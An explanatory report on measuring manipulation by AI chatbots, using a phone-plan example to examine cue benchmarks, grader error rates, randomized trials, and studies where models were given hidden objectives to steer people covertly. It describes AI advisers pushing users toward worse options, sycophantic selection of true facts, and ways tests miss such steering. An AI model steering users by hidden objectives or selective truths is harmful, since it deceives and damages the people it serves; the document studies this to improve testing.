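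Disclosure of goals is easy to test if the rule specifies the wording and where it must appear, for instance by requiring the chatbot to write "we earn more if you choose B" before it recommends anything. Someone also has to compare the notice with the chatbot's instructions and training, in case the notice is out of date. It is still unclear whether the notice makes any difference, and in the e-book experiment a warning and labels made little difference.

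The company can also avoid rewarding the chatbot for its effects on users during training. It could reward answers that match the price list and explanations that trained reviewers approve, and never reward sales, ratings or chat length. An auditor can check this by reading the training code and its input data. The chatbot might still have learned manipulative habits from internet text, and rewarding reviewer approval may encourage a confident tone or touching stories if the reviewers like them.

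A chatbot could satisfy all four rules and still manipulate someone. Suppose it tells every customer that the company earns more on B, then tells a true and moving story about a man who ran out of data on the night his daughter was trying to reach him. It has no personal records, it says nothing false, and its reviewers liked the story. Most customers ignore the story and compare prices, but one who worries about losing touch with his own daughter buys a plan he doesn't need.

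## Testing what the system says: manipulative cues and what they predict

Someone who read the chatbot's story about the man who ran out of data might well call it manipulative. A cue test collects such judgements systematically. The tester lists the tactics, or cues, to look for and has the chatbot hold many conversations with real or simulated customers. People mark the cues in a sample of its replies, and a language model that agrees with them well enough marks the rest. The result is the system's propensity, the share of its replies that contain a cue (for example, 9%).

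This rate also depends on whether it counts replies or conversations. Suppose every conversation has five replies and 9% of all replies contain a cue. The share of conversations containing a cue could then be anywhere from 9%, if the replies with cues fill whole conversations, to 45%, if no conversation has more than one such reply.

### Eight cues and 10,101 people

A low rate of manipulative cues is reassuring only if the cues are related to effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this link in nine studies, one on each of three subjects in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, how to divide an imaginary investment between a safe and a risky fund, or a choice between two invented health supplements.

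About a third of the participants then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. One was free, such as signing a petition, and the other cost them part of a bonus payment.

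The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception. In the public policy studies, a language model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common.

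The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" applies to participants who started against the promoted side. "Strengthened view" applies to everyone else and means moving at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
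|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46* | 49* |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55* | 56* |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39* | 40* |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62* | 65* |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17 | 42* | 49* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60* | 62* |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55* |
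| Health: strengthened view | 58 | 50* | 59 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the cue rate but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. A tester who compared the two versions by their cues would have rated the steered one far worse, although people responded to both in much the same way. Some individual cues were associated with more belief change and others with less, but the cues were not randomly assigned. If the model used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, guilt would look ineffective even if it worked.

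Cues may still matter. On health, 55% of people changed sides under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering, a significant difference. The researchers graded only the policy conversations for cues, so the study can't show whether cues caused the difference.

The size of an effect also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards on other topics. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The effects were largest in finance, where the researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details better than cards could. If so, some of the 65% who changed sides may have learned something.

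Indian participants strengthened their views on policy and health less often than British and American participants did, but they were more likely to take both the free and the paid steps. A tester who measured only beliefs would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who measured only actions. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus.

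The researchers also ran policy conversations with simulated participants, giving them different levels of expertise and resistance. The cue rates were 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, both more than twice as high as with real people. When they told the model simply to help the participant decide, the rate was 1.9%. They think simulated participants converse differently from real ones. If the limit were 10%, the model under non-explicit steering would pass a test with real people but fail one with simulated participants.

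### Whose list of cues?

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on a different list, seven tactics from Noggle's work. They include guilt-tripping, peer pressure and "negging", which makes people feel bad about themselves and presents agreement as the remedy. Language models wrote both sides of each conversation, and seven paid annotators judged the results. The annotators found manipulation in 84% of conversations where the chatbot was instructed to use one of the tactics, 75% where it was instructed only to persuade, and 10% where it was instructed to be helpful.

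Gaslighting was the most common tactic in the persuasive conversations, at 56%. The benchmark defines it as making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. Read literally, this definition covers a phone chatbot that correctly tells a customer she has misjudged her data use.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their intentions. One of its six categories is "user retention", which includes fostering a sense of friendship. Many of the prompts in this category come from simulated users who are lonely and ask for company, so a kind reply can count against the model. Another category covers harmful text that the user requested, such as an essay in praise of starvation diets, which is dangerous but doesn't manipulate the person who asked for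 it. The benchmark leaves out fake urgency, fake scarcity and "confirmshaming" (making people feel ashamed to decline), partly because chatbots seldom used them, though a sales chatbot might well use all three.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.4, a hidden goal in each of 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. A language model then read each model's replies and written reasoning and scored its use of 15 strategies. The scoring instructions were to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the reasoning showed a purpose behind it. The same empathetic sentence can therefore be judged innocent or manipulative depending on text the user never sees. This suits a definition of manipulation that requires intent, but it makes the score depend on how much of its planning a model writes down.

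The next table applies the four lists, as written, to messages the phone chatbot might send.

| Message | Akbulut and colleagues | Contro and colleagues | Kran and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the offer on B ends tonight | False urgency | No matching tactic | Left out | False urgency |
| "Your daughter will think you don't care" | Appeal to guilt | Guilt-tripping | No matching category | Emotional blackmail |
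| An offer to chat every day with a lonely customer | No matching cue | No matching tactic | User retention | Depends on the reasoning |
| Only the complaints about A, all true | No matching cue | No matching tactic | No matching category | Depends on the reasoning |

A false deadline counts against the chatbot on only two of the four lists, and an offer of friendship is certain to count against it on only one. A company that could choose its own benchmark could therefore often determine its chatbot's result.

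Yue and colleagues also scored the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its independent judgement. Among the three most common strategies, only flattery and excessive sympathy went with lower resistance. Resistance fell most steeply with rarer strategies, such as inventing facts and faking authority. This is another reason not to weight every cue equally, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment on people would provide. The same language model scored both the manipulation and the resistance. The simulated user was also instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot exploited its weaknesses, so part of the effect came from the instructions.

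### What the grader gets wrong

A grader makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of replies with a cue that it flags, and its specificity is the share of replies without a cue that it leaves alone. Suppose the phone chatbot uses a cue in 1% of its replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Reply contains a cue | Reply contains no cue | Total |
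|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader's measured rate is 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate, so the chatbot would fail a specification that allows at most 5%. Only 80 of the grader's 575 flags (about 14%) are correct.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%

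But when cues are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 96%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 2.3%, and if it were 94.25%, the true rate would be zero. Checking the grader on 500 harmless replies gives its specificity only to within about 2 percentage points either way, which isn't precise enough to distinguish these cases. High rates are much less affected, and a reported 30% would correct to about 33%.

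A detector's precision on a benchmark doesn't predict its precision in ordinary use either. In the tests by Contro and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 96% of manipulative conversations, and 87% of its flags were right. But about two thirds of the conversations were manipulative, so these figures imply that it flagged nearly 30% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 1% of conversations were manipulative, about 3% of its flags would be right. Contro and colleagues warn that false alarms would probably overwhelm true ones in large-scale monitoring.

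Both calculations assume that somebody knows the correct labels. The grader that Akbulut and colleagues used was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, it matched lay raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who labelled a small sample of the harder set agreed more with the grader (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance) than with the lay raters (−0.046). The researchers take this as a sign that the grader has learned a more stable idea of the cues than lay people have, but 0.15 is barely better than chance.

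Even graders that agree well with people can report different rates. Kran and colleagues had three language models grade the same replies, and each matched human annotators on 86% to 89% of labels. The average rate of dark patterns was 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48% with GPT-4o. With a limit of 40%, the average model would pass under one grader and fail under the other two. Rankings varied less than rates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the 14 models under all three graders. A cue test may therefore be better at comparing two chatbots than at checking one against a limit.

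### Where a cue test earns its place

Despite these errors, a cue test is useful because a company can run it overnight, before release, without exposing anyone to a manipulative chatbot, and can repeat it after every update. And if manipulation is a harm in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, a cue such as an attempt to make customers feel guilty is wrong even if they all ignore it.

Labels become much more reliable when the test covers one situation and a short list of tactics. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined only what companion apps write when a user says goodbye. Its two raters agreed almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.91 for every app. In five of the apps, 13.5% to 59% of replies were manipulative, most often by suggesting the user was leaving too soon. A sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The phone company could similarly test only what its chatbot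 writes after a customer decides to stay on plan A.

Detecting cues can also help users during a conversation. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* labels tactics from a list of 17 as they appear, and explains how they work and what hidden aim they may serve. In an experiment, 488 people talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that aim than those who didn't. False warnings mattered little because every participant's chatbot was manipulative. On a mostly honest chatbot with a cue rate of 1%, the grader in the worked example would give about six false warnings for every correct one, and users might learn to ignore the warnings or to distrust good advice.

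Cue tests are weakest when a chatbot manipulates by choosing which truths to tell. A chatbot that mentions only the complaints about plan A could send 10,000 replies with no cue from most of these lists. The same tests might flag another chatbot for telling a worried customer that it is sorry to hear about his mother before it finds him a plan with free calls to the hospital. The company could require any reply that mentions complaints about one plan to mention those about the other, and a simple program could check this. But the rule would catch only an omission that somebody had anticipated.

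## Testing effects on people with randomized experiments

A chatbot that mentions only the complaints about plan A can change how many people buy plan B, even if a grader finds no cue in what it says. A randomized trial can measure that change. Chance decides who talks to the chatbot and who goes into the control group, so the two groups (the "arms" of the trial) are alike on average in everything else, including the parts of human psychology that nobody knows how to model. The tester observes participants' actual reactions and doesn't need a human model to predict them.

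In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues for trials on similar grounds. Automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but an argument's effect depends on the reader, their prior beliefs, and the context. Existing theories of belief are also a poor substitute for trials. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation. Models based on likelihood ratios, which Bayes's rule uses to weigh evidence, did not capture three patterns in the data.

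A successful trial supports the claim that this version of the chatbot, compared with this control, changed this outcome by less than a stated amount, on average, among people like these, over this period. The tester has to choose each of these elements, and a poor choice can make the result nearly useless.

### The comparison and the outcome

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who saw an AI's list of treatment options with clinicians who had no AI advice. Seeing the list raised the share who chose one of its plans from 15.6% to 38.5%. The share rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the advice was good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when it was poor. The researchers could separate help from harm only because they had graded the advice beforehand, in addition to recording whether clinicians followed it.

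A control arm that gets the same content in another form answers a narrower question. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) analysed a trial in which a GPT-4o agent led people through a career-planning programme while the control arm did the same programme as a written survey. The people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than those who took the survey. Since the programme was the same, something about the conversation was responsible. Harari coded all 17,930 turns and found a likely cause. The survey presented each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. This correlation is weaker evidence than the trial result because the agent did not press people at random. People who were already doubtful may have hesitated more, which would have led the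 agent to press them more.

It is usually better to measure the outcome by recording what people do than by asking them what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

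The outcome also determines how long the trial has to last. *Test, learn, adapt* (2026), by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, attributes the cost and length of some trials mostly to the questions they are designed to answer, which are often about long-term outcomes. A phone company can count sales of plan B in an afternoon, but it has to wait for several bills to learn whether customers are paying for data they never use. Gausen reports studies in which people came to seek more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, which a trial of a single chat could not have found.

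### Why "no significant effect" proves little

Suppose the phone chatbot raises the share of people choosing B from 30% to 50%, and a tester assigns 50 people to each arm. Nearly half of such trials would show no significant difference at the usual 5% level, because chance variation in groups this small can hide even a 20-point effect. With 20 people per arm, about three quarters would show no significant difference. If a company could pass by finding no significant effect, it would have the best chance of passing with the smallest trial allowed.

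A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The tester starts by assuming that the chatbot's effect is at least as large as the limit, and passes the chatbot only if the data make this implausible, which means the upper end of the confidence interval has to fall below the limit. A small trial gives a wide interval, so the chatbot will probably fail.

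The number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

Here δ is the limit, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The value 1.645 gives a chatbot whose effect is exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a chatbot with no effect an 80% chance. Ruling out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,240 people per arm. Ruling out an effect about a third as large, 0.034, takes about 10,700 per arm, nearly nine times as many.

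These units convert into sales. If 45% of customers choose B after the leaflet, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no choice is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.5. So 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points, which is the phone company's limit, and 0.034 standard deviations is 1.7 points.

The calculation assumes that the true effect is zero. If a chatbot adds 2.5 points, the trial needs about 4,950 people per arm for the same 80% chance of passing. The phone company's chatbot adds 5 points, since 50% of its users choose B. A rule that forbids more than 5 points allows this effect, but a trial of any size would pass the chatbot only about 5% of the time. Authors therefore have to set the limit somewhat above the largest effect they are willing to accept.

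The phone company's rule also applies separately to every age group. With six age groups and 1,240 people per arm in each, a chatbot with no effect would pass in all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,360 people per arm in each age group, or about 14,200 per arm in total.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose pension portfolios after seeing different versions of AI advice, and no version made a statistically significant difference to how closely they followed the recommendation. One version moved people an estimated 0.030 closer to the recommended portfolio on the study's scale (standard error 0.021), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.071 closer to 0.011 further away. If a specification had limited this shift to 0.05, the null result could not have shown that the advice met the limit, because the interval includes larger shifts.

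A company can still pass by luck if it keeps running trials. A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each trial, so over 14 trials it has about an even chance of passing at least once. The usual protection is to publicly register each trial and its planned analysis before the trial begins, and to count the failed trials.

### Steering that averages to zero

Suppose 45% of customers would choose B over A after reading the leaflet. A chatbot instead pushes half of them towards B and the other half towards A, regardless of what they need, and each push moves 20 people in every 100. Then 65% of those pushed towards B and 25% of those pushed towards A choose B, so the average is still 45%. A trial that compared the chatbot with the leaflet would find no effect on sales, even with ten million customers.

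The tester can reveal the steering by flipping a coin for each customer to decide which plan the chatbot favours, then comparing customers pushed towards B with those pushed towards A. The difference is 65 − 25 = 40 points.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this design in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment on experts that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The researchers asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Anthropic's coding agent, and then to recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

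Before making a final recommendation, each analyst made four decisions that had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to argue honestly for that answer. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent wasn't allowed to falsify data and was to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

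Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 86% choose A when the agent favours A, and about 14% do when it favours B, so the agent changes the share choosing A by 72 percentage points. A conventional control arm, in which analysts work alone, could have missed this effect entirely. Because coin flips decided which answer the agent favoured, half of the analysts with the agent choose A on average, and if analysts working alone also split evenly, the two arms would match.

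Few of the analysts described this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin toss. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture, as the estate agents' denials also suggest.

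Indifference can't explain all of the high agreement, because when analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time. It may explain some of the agreement, since both answers were defensible and many analysts probably had no view. Cornelißen reports that on 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

One non-significant result in the study is not reassuring. The agent's lean on the final recommendation moved it by 17 points, which was not significant with 50 people (p = 0.069). However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can steer a conclusion by steering the steps that lead to it, which a specification covering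 only the final choice would miss.

The 86% shouldn't be taken as a general rate, because the researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, used one task with synthetic data, and recruited people who knew the method but not farming. They also registered their analysis only after the first 17 participants had started. *Everything but the Software* (2026) reports that 50 of the 61 recruited analysts used the agent.

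Agents may favor some options without being instructed to. When assigned no preferences, the agent in the study chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Slama, Souly and colleagues found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that five leading models, without being told to, gave donation advice that matched their own preferences. If millions of people consult the same model, such a leaning could move them all in one direction.

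Assigning the direction in which a chatbot steers people measures how far it can steer them, but it changes the chatbot. To test the chatbot as the company will deploy it, the tester could first run it on every customer's file and record which plan it would recommend. The tester would then randomly assign customers to talk to the chatbot or not, and compare the two groups separately among customers it would send to plan A and those it would send to plan B, so that the two effects could not cancel out. This works only if the chatbot chooses which plan to recommend based on the file and not on something the customer says later.

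### Advisers with hidden objectives

In the coin-flip study, participants lost nothing by following the agent. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that tried to get people to choose badly. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026.

The 233 participants each considered three everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three worse ones. When the options were products, a worse one might be a product that didn't exist, did more than the buyer needed, or tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden objective. Nonalgorithmic's *The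 AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it as a score of 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad one, and nothing for the best. The third adviser had the same objective and a set of psychological tactics.

The two misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight times. (Odds are not probabilities. Multiplying the odds by five would take a share of 20% to 56%.) The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still called the advisers helpful:

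| Adviser | Financial problems: called it helpful | Emotional problems: called it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

In a satisfaction survey after the emotional problems, people would have rated the adviser with a hidden objective within one point of the helpful one. The psychological tactics didn't reliably increase the effect, which is consistent with the weak link between cues and effects that Akbulut and colleagues found. The tactics made the adviser look less helpful, and in the financial problems they led more people to mention an ulterior motive without being asked. A company that wanted to steer customers might therefore do better to give its chatbot a hidden objective without the tactics.

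The comparison supports a stronger conclusion than a change in beliefs would, because the researchers designed both the hidden objective and the worse options. But participants rated options in hypothetical problems, and nobody had to buy the fitness tracker. The advisers also had participants' personality profiles, which a phone company usually wouldn't have. The trial's 699 observations come from 233 people who gave three answers each. Each person's answers are probably related, so they carry less information than answers from 699 people would.

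### Large trials of political persuasion

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and published them in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. AISI, whose researchers worked on the study, reports over 76,000 participants across three experiments, which would be enough for seven arms of 10,700 people each. The researchers found that extra training for persuasion and the choice of instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size or personalization did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

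This is a reason to check facts and effects in the same trial. If one version of the phone chatbot sells more of plan B than another and also makes more false statements about plan A, the company would not find both differences by checking only the sales figures or only the price list.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of research, including dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. In short text conversations, AI systems were better than human experts at changing people's views. Gausen puts the persuasive effect of leading models at 12 to 16 percentage points. That is well above a limit of 5 points, though a political opinion stated minutes after a chat may be easier to change than a vote or a purchase.

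In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) doubts that the AIs' advantage carries over to the world outside, and finds it surprisingly hard to tell how persuasive current models are. Trials may overstate persuasiveness because participants have agreed to read what the chatbot writes, while customers can close the window. But short trials may also understate it, because they don't measure the effect of a chatbot with a memory coming back the next week, as a real salesperson or friend can.

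### Harms too rare for a trial

A chatbot can stay within a limit on average effects and still badly harm a few people. Suppose 3,000 people use the chatbot in a trial and none comes to serious harm. If the true risk were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the trial can rule out only risks above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, a 0.1% risk would mean serious harm to about 100,000 people.

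If no cases occur among n people, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million participants. Sharma and colleagues rated about one in 1,300 Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 conversations would have a 10% chance of including none of these cases.

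People who never talk to a chatbot also come to harm, so a few cases among users don't show that the chatbot caused them. If 0.1% of customers would get into serious debt within a year without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that rate, a year-long trial would need about 23,500 people per arm to detect the increase with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Only a company with many customers can run trials much larger than this. It could release the chatbot to a random 90% of them and leave the other 10% with the leaflet for some months. With two million customers, the control arm would have 200,000 people, but a harmful chatbot would reach the other 1.8 million. It seems better to start with a small random share and enlarge it in stages, stopping if the two arms diverge. The company also needs people's consent, which Facebook's experiment with its users' emotions was criticized for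 lacking.

### People and versions left out

Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was the right decision for the participants, but the results therefore don't cover the people a specification most needs to protect. In the preprint, participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option in the financial problems. The researchers examined many traits, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the effect on the people they excluded could be larger than the one they measured.

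Even a trial that admits everyone will include few vulnerable people. If 2% of customers are vulnerable, a tester who wants 1,240 of them in each arm has to recruit about 62,000 people per arm or look for vulnerable people directly. An effect of 50 points on that 2% would change the overall average by only one point, which is well within the phone company's limit.

Researchers also can't ethically give compulsive gamblers a manipulative chatbot to measure their losses. Debriefing participants afterwards may not undo the harm. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a biased writing assistant. Their opinions moved towards its bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented this.

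Researchers have found ways to keep the stakes low, but each leaves something untested. Hypothetical choices put nothing at risk, but they may not predict what people do with their own money. Choosing between two defensible options, as in the coin-flip study, is safe because neither is worse, but for the same reason a study of such choices can't measure harm. A trial of a product that the company sincerely believes is safe raises fewer objections if an independent person can stop it early, because participants then face no more risk than customers would if the company released the product without a trial.

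All of these results apply to the version that people used. Sabour and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2025, so the advisers they tested were at least 19 months old when the journal published the results. The phone company could rerun its trial after every update, but with monthly updates and 2,480 people per trial, that would take nearly 30,000 people a year. It might instead run a new trial only after changes to the model, the instructions or the training reward, and use cue tests between trials to look for unexpected differences. Cues predict effects poorly, so a cue test could justify running a new trial more easily than skipping one.

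### From persuasion to manipulation

A large effect in a trial is evidence of persuasion, which can include honest explanation. Whether it is also evidence of manipulation depends on the definition. The agent in the coin-flip study argued honestly and applied no pressure, so its behavior would not count as manipulation under the pressure account. It probably would under the hidden-influence account, because nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a side.

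A better choice of what to randomize can bring the measurement closer to the concept. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the phone chatbot's instructions favour A or B, and the tester works out from past bills which plan would be cheaper for each customer. The trial might give these shares choosing B:

| Customers for whom | Instructions favour A | Instructions favour B |
|---|---|---|
| A is cheaper | 15% | 40% |
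| B is cheaper | 60% | 85% |

The customers' own needs make a difference of 45 points, and the company's wishes make a difference of 25. The specification could limit the effect of the company's wishes to 5 points and set no limit on the effect of customers' needs. Unlike a limit on sales, this rule would not penalize a chatbot for explaining the plans better than the leaflet does. A chatbot that lied about A whenever the company preferred B would fail the test if its lies changed enough customers' choices. The tester can check this using customers' bills and choices, without a model of how customers think.

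A chatbot that frightened every customer into buying whichever plan was cheaper for her would still pass the rule. The rule would also miss a preference for B learned in training, as would the test that swaps the plans' profit margins, because the preference would raise sales of B equally in both columns. The tester could look for this preference by comparing customers who used the chatbot with customers who got the leaflet, separately for those who would save with A and those who would save with B.

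## Checking many small influences together

A chatbot can change most customers' minds with messages that each have almost no effect. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of choosing plan B, and each message from the phone company's chatbot multiplies her odds of choosing it by about 1.05. (More exactly, each message adds 0.05 to her log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.) The first message raises her chance from 10% to 10.5%. If the effects add up, her log-odds after sixty messages are

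ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 60 × 0.05 ≈ −2.2 + 3 = 0.8

which corresponds to a 69% chance.

The company's rule allows a rise of 5 percentage points. Each message complies because it adds at most about 1.25 points, but the total exceeds 5 points at the tenth message. Testing the messages one at a time would also be very expensive, because detecting the first message's effect would require a trial with nearly 70,000 people per arm.

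The 69% figure depends on the effects adding up. If a fifth of the accumulated effect faded before each new message, her chance would level off at about 12.5%. A trial of the first message would give the same result in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

### When every step passes

Engineers call a property compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. A limit on influence may not be compositional because small influences can add up, true statements can mislead in combination, a person may approve of a step only because earlier steps changed her, and separate systems can reinforce each other.

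Two true statements can mislead together even if neither would alone. Suppose the chatbot writes "You used 9 gigabytes in August" and, two messages later, "Plan A includes 8 gigabytes". The two messages suggest that Plan A is too small for the customer, but she was on holiday in August and uses about 3 gigabytes in every other month.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a long conversation of this kind. In each round, the user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. The user then updates her belief by Bayes's rule. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and otherwise supports the false one. One version of the chatbot never says anything false but reports whichever fact better supports the opinion the user has just voiced.

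When she voices the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so she hears support for her mistake that often, although only 40% of all facts support it. If she assumes that the chatbot picks facts at random, each fact she hears multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 1.5. After hearing twelve more facts for the false answer than for the true one, she goes from 50% to over 99% certainty in the false answer.

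Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each setting. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common, but neither this restriction nor telling the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic eliminated it. The chatbot had no goal of convincing the user of either answer, so a test for intent to persuade would have found nothing. The simulated users reasoned perfectly, and Chandra and colleagues argue that real people should not be expected to do better.

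A fact-checker who reads one message at a time can't catch a chatbot that misleads a customer through its selection of true facts. A tester could instead show some people everything the chatbot told her and others her full billing history, then ask each group which plan suits her. If the answers differ, the selection is misleading.

A user can also approve every step in a series but reject the series as a whole. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and will accept any upgrade that costs at most 10% more than she is used to paying. Five upgrades of 10% take her to $32.21. She agrees to each one, but would have refused a $32 plan at the start. Similarly, in Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob approves of the later conspiracy theories only because the first one changed him. A tester who asks for approval after each step will hear "yes" every time. Asking similar customers who still pay $20 about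 the whole series would reveal the problem.

### Systems that are harmless apart

Suppose the phone chatbot recommends a larger plan to customers who use most of their data allowance, and a video app raises its picture quality for customers with larger plans. A tester who held a customer's viewing habits and picture quality fixed would find the chatbot's advice accurate, and one who held her plan fixed would find the app's setting convenient. But together they can move her to the most expensive plan, because each upgrade raises her picture quality, which uses more data and leads the chatbot to recommend another upgrade.

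Computer security researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s. They wanted systems with noninterference, meaning that what ordinary users see never depends on what users with access to secrets do. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) discusses an example by Daryl McCullough in which two programs each have a version of this property, but the system formed by connecting them does not.

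Each program receives secret requests and answers them. An outsider can send "cancel". If the program has answered every request so far, it may reply "nothing to cancel", and in McLean's version it does so half the time. If the program answers requests fast enough, the outsider sees this reply equally often whether or not there have been any secret requests, and so learns nothing from it.

Suppose engineers connect the programs so that each one's answers become the other's requests. A single secret request then passes back and forth forever, and the two programs can never both reply "nothing to cancel". If nobody makes a secret request, both give that reply 25% of the time. So an outsider who sees both programs give that reply knows that nobody made a secret request, which neither program would have revealed alone.

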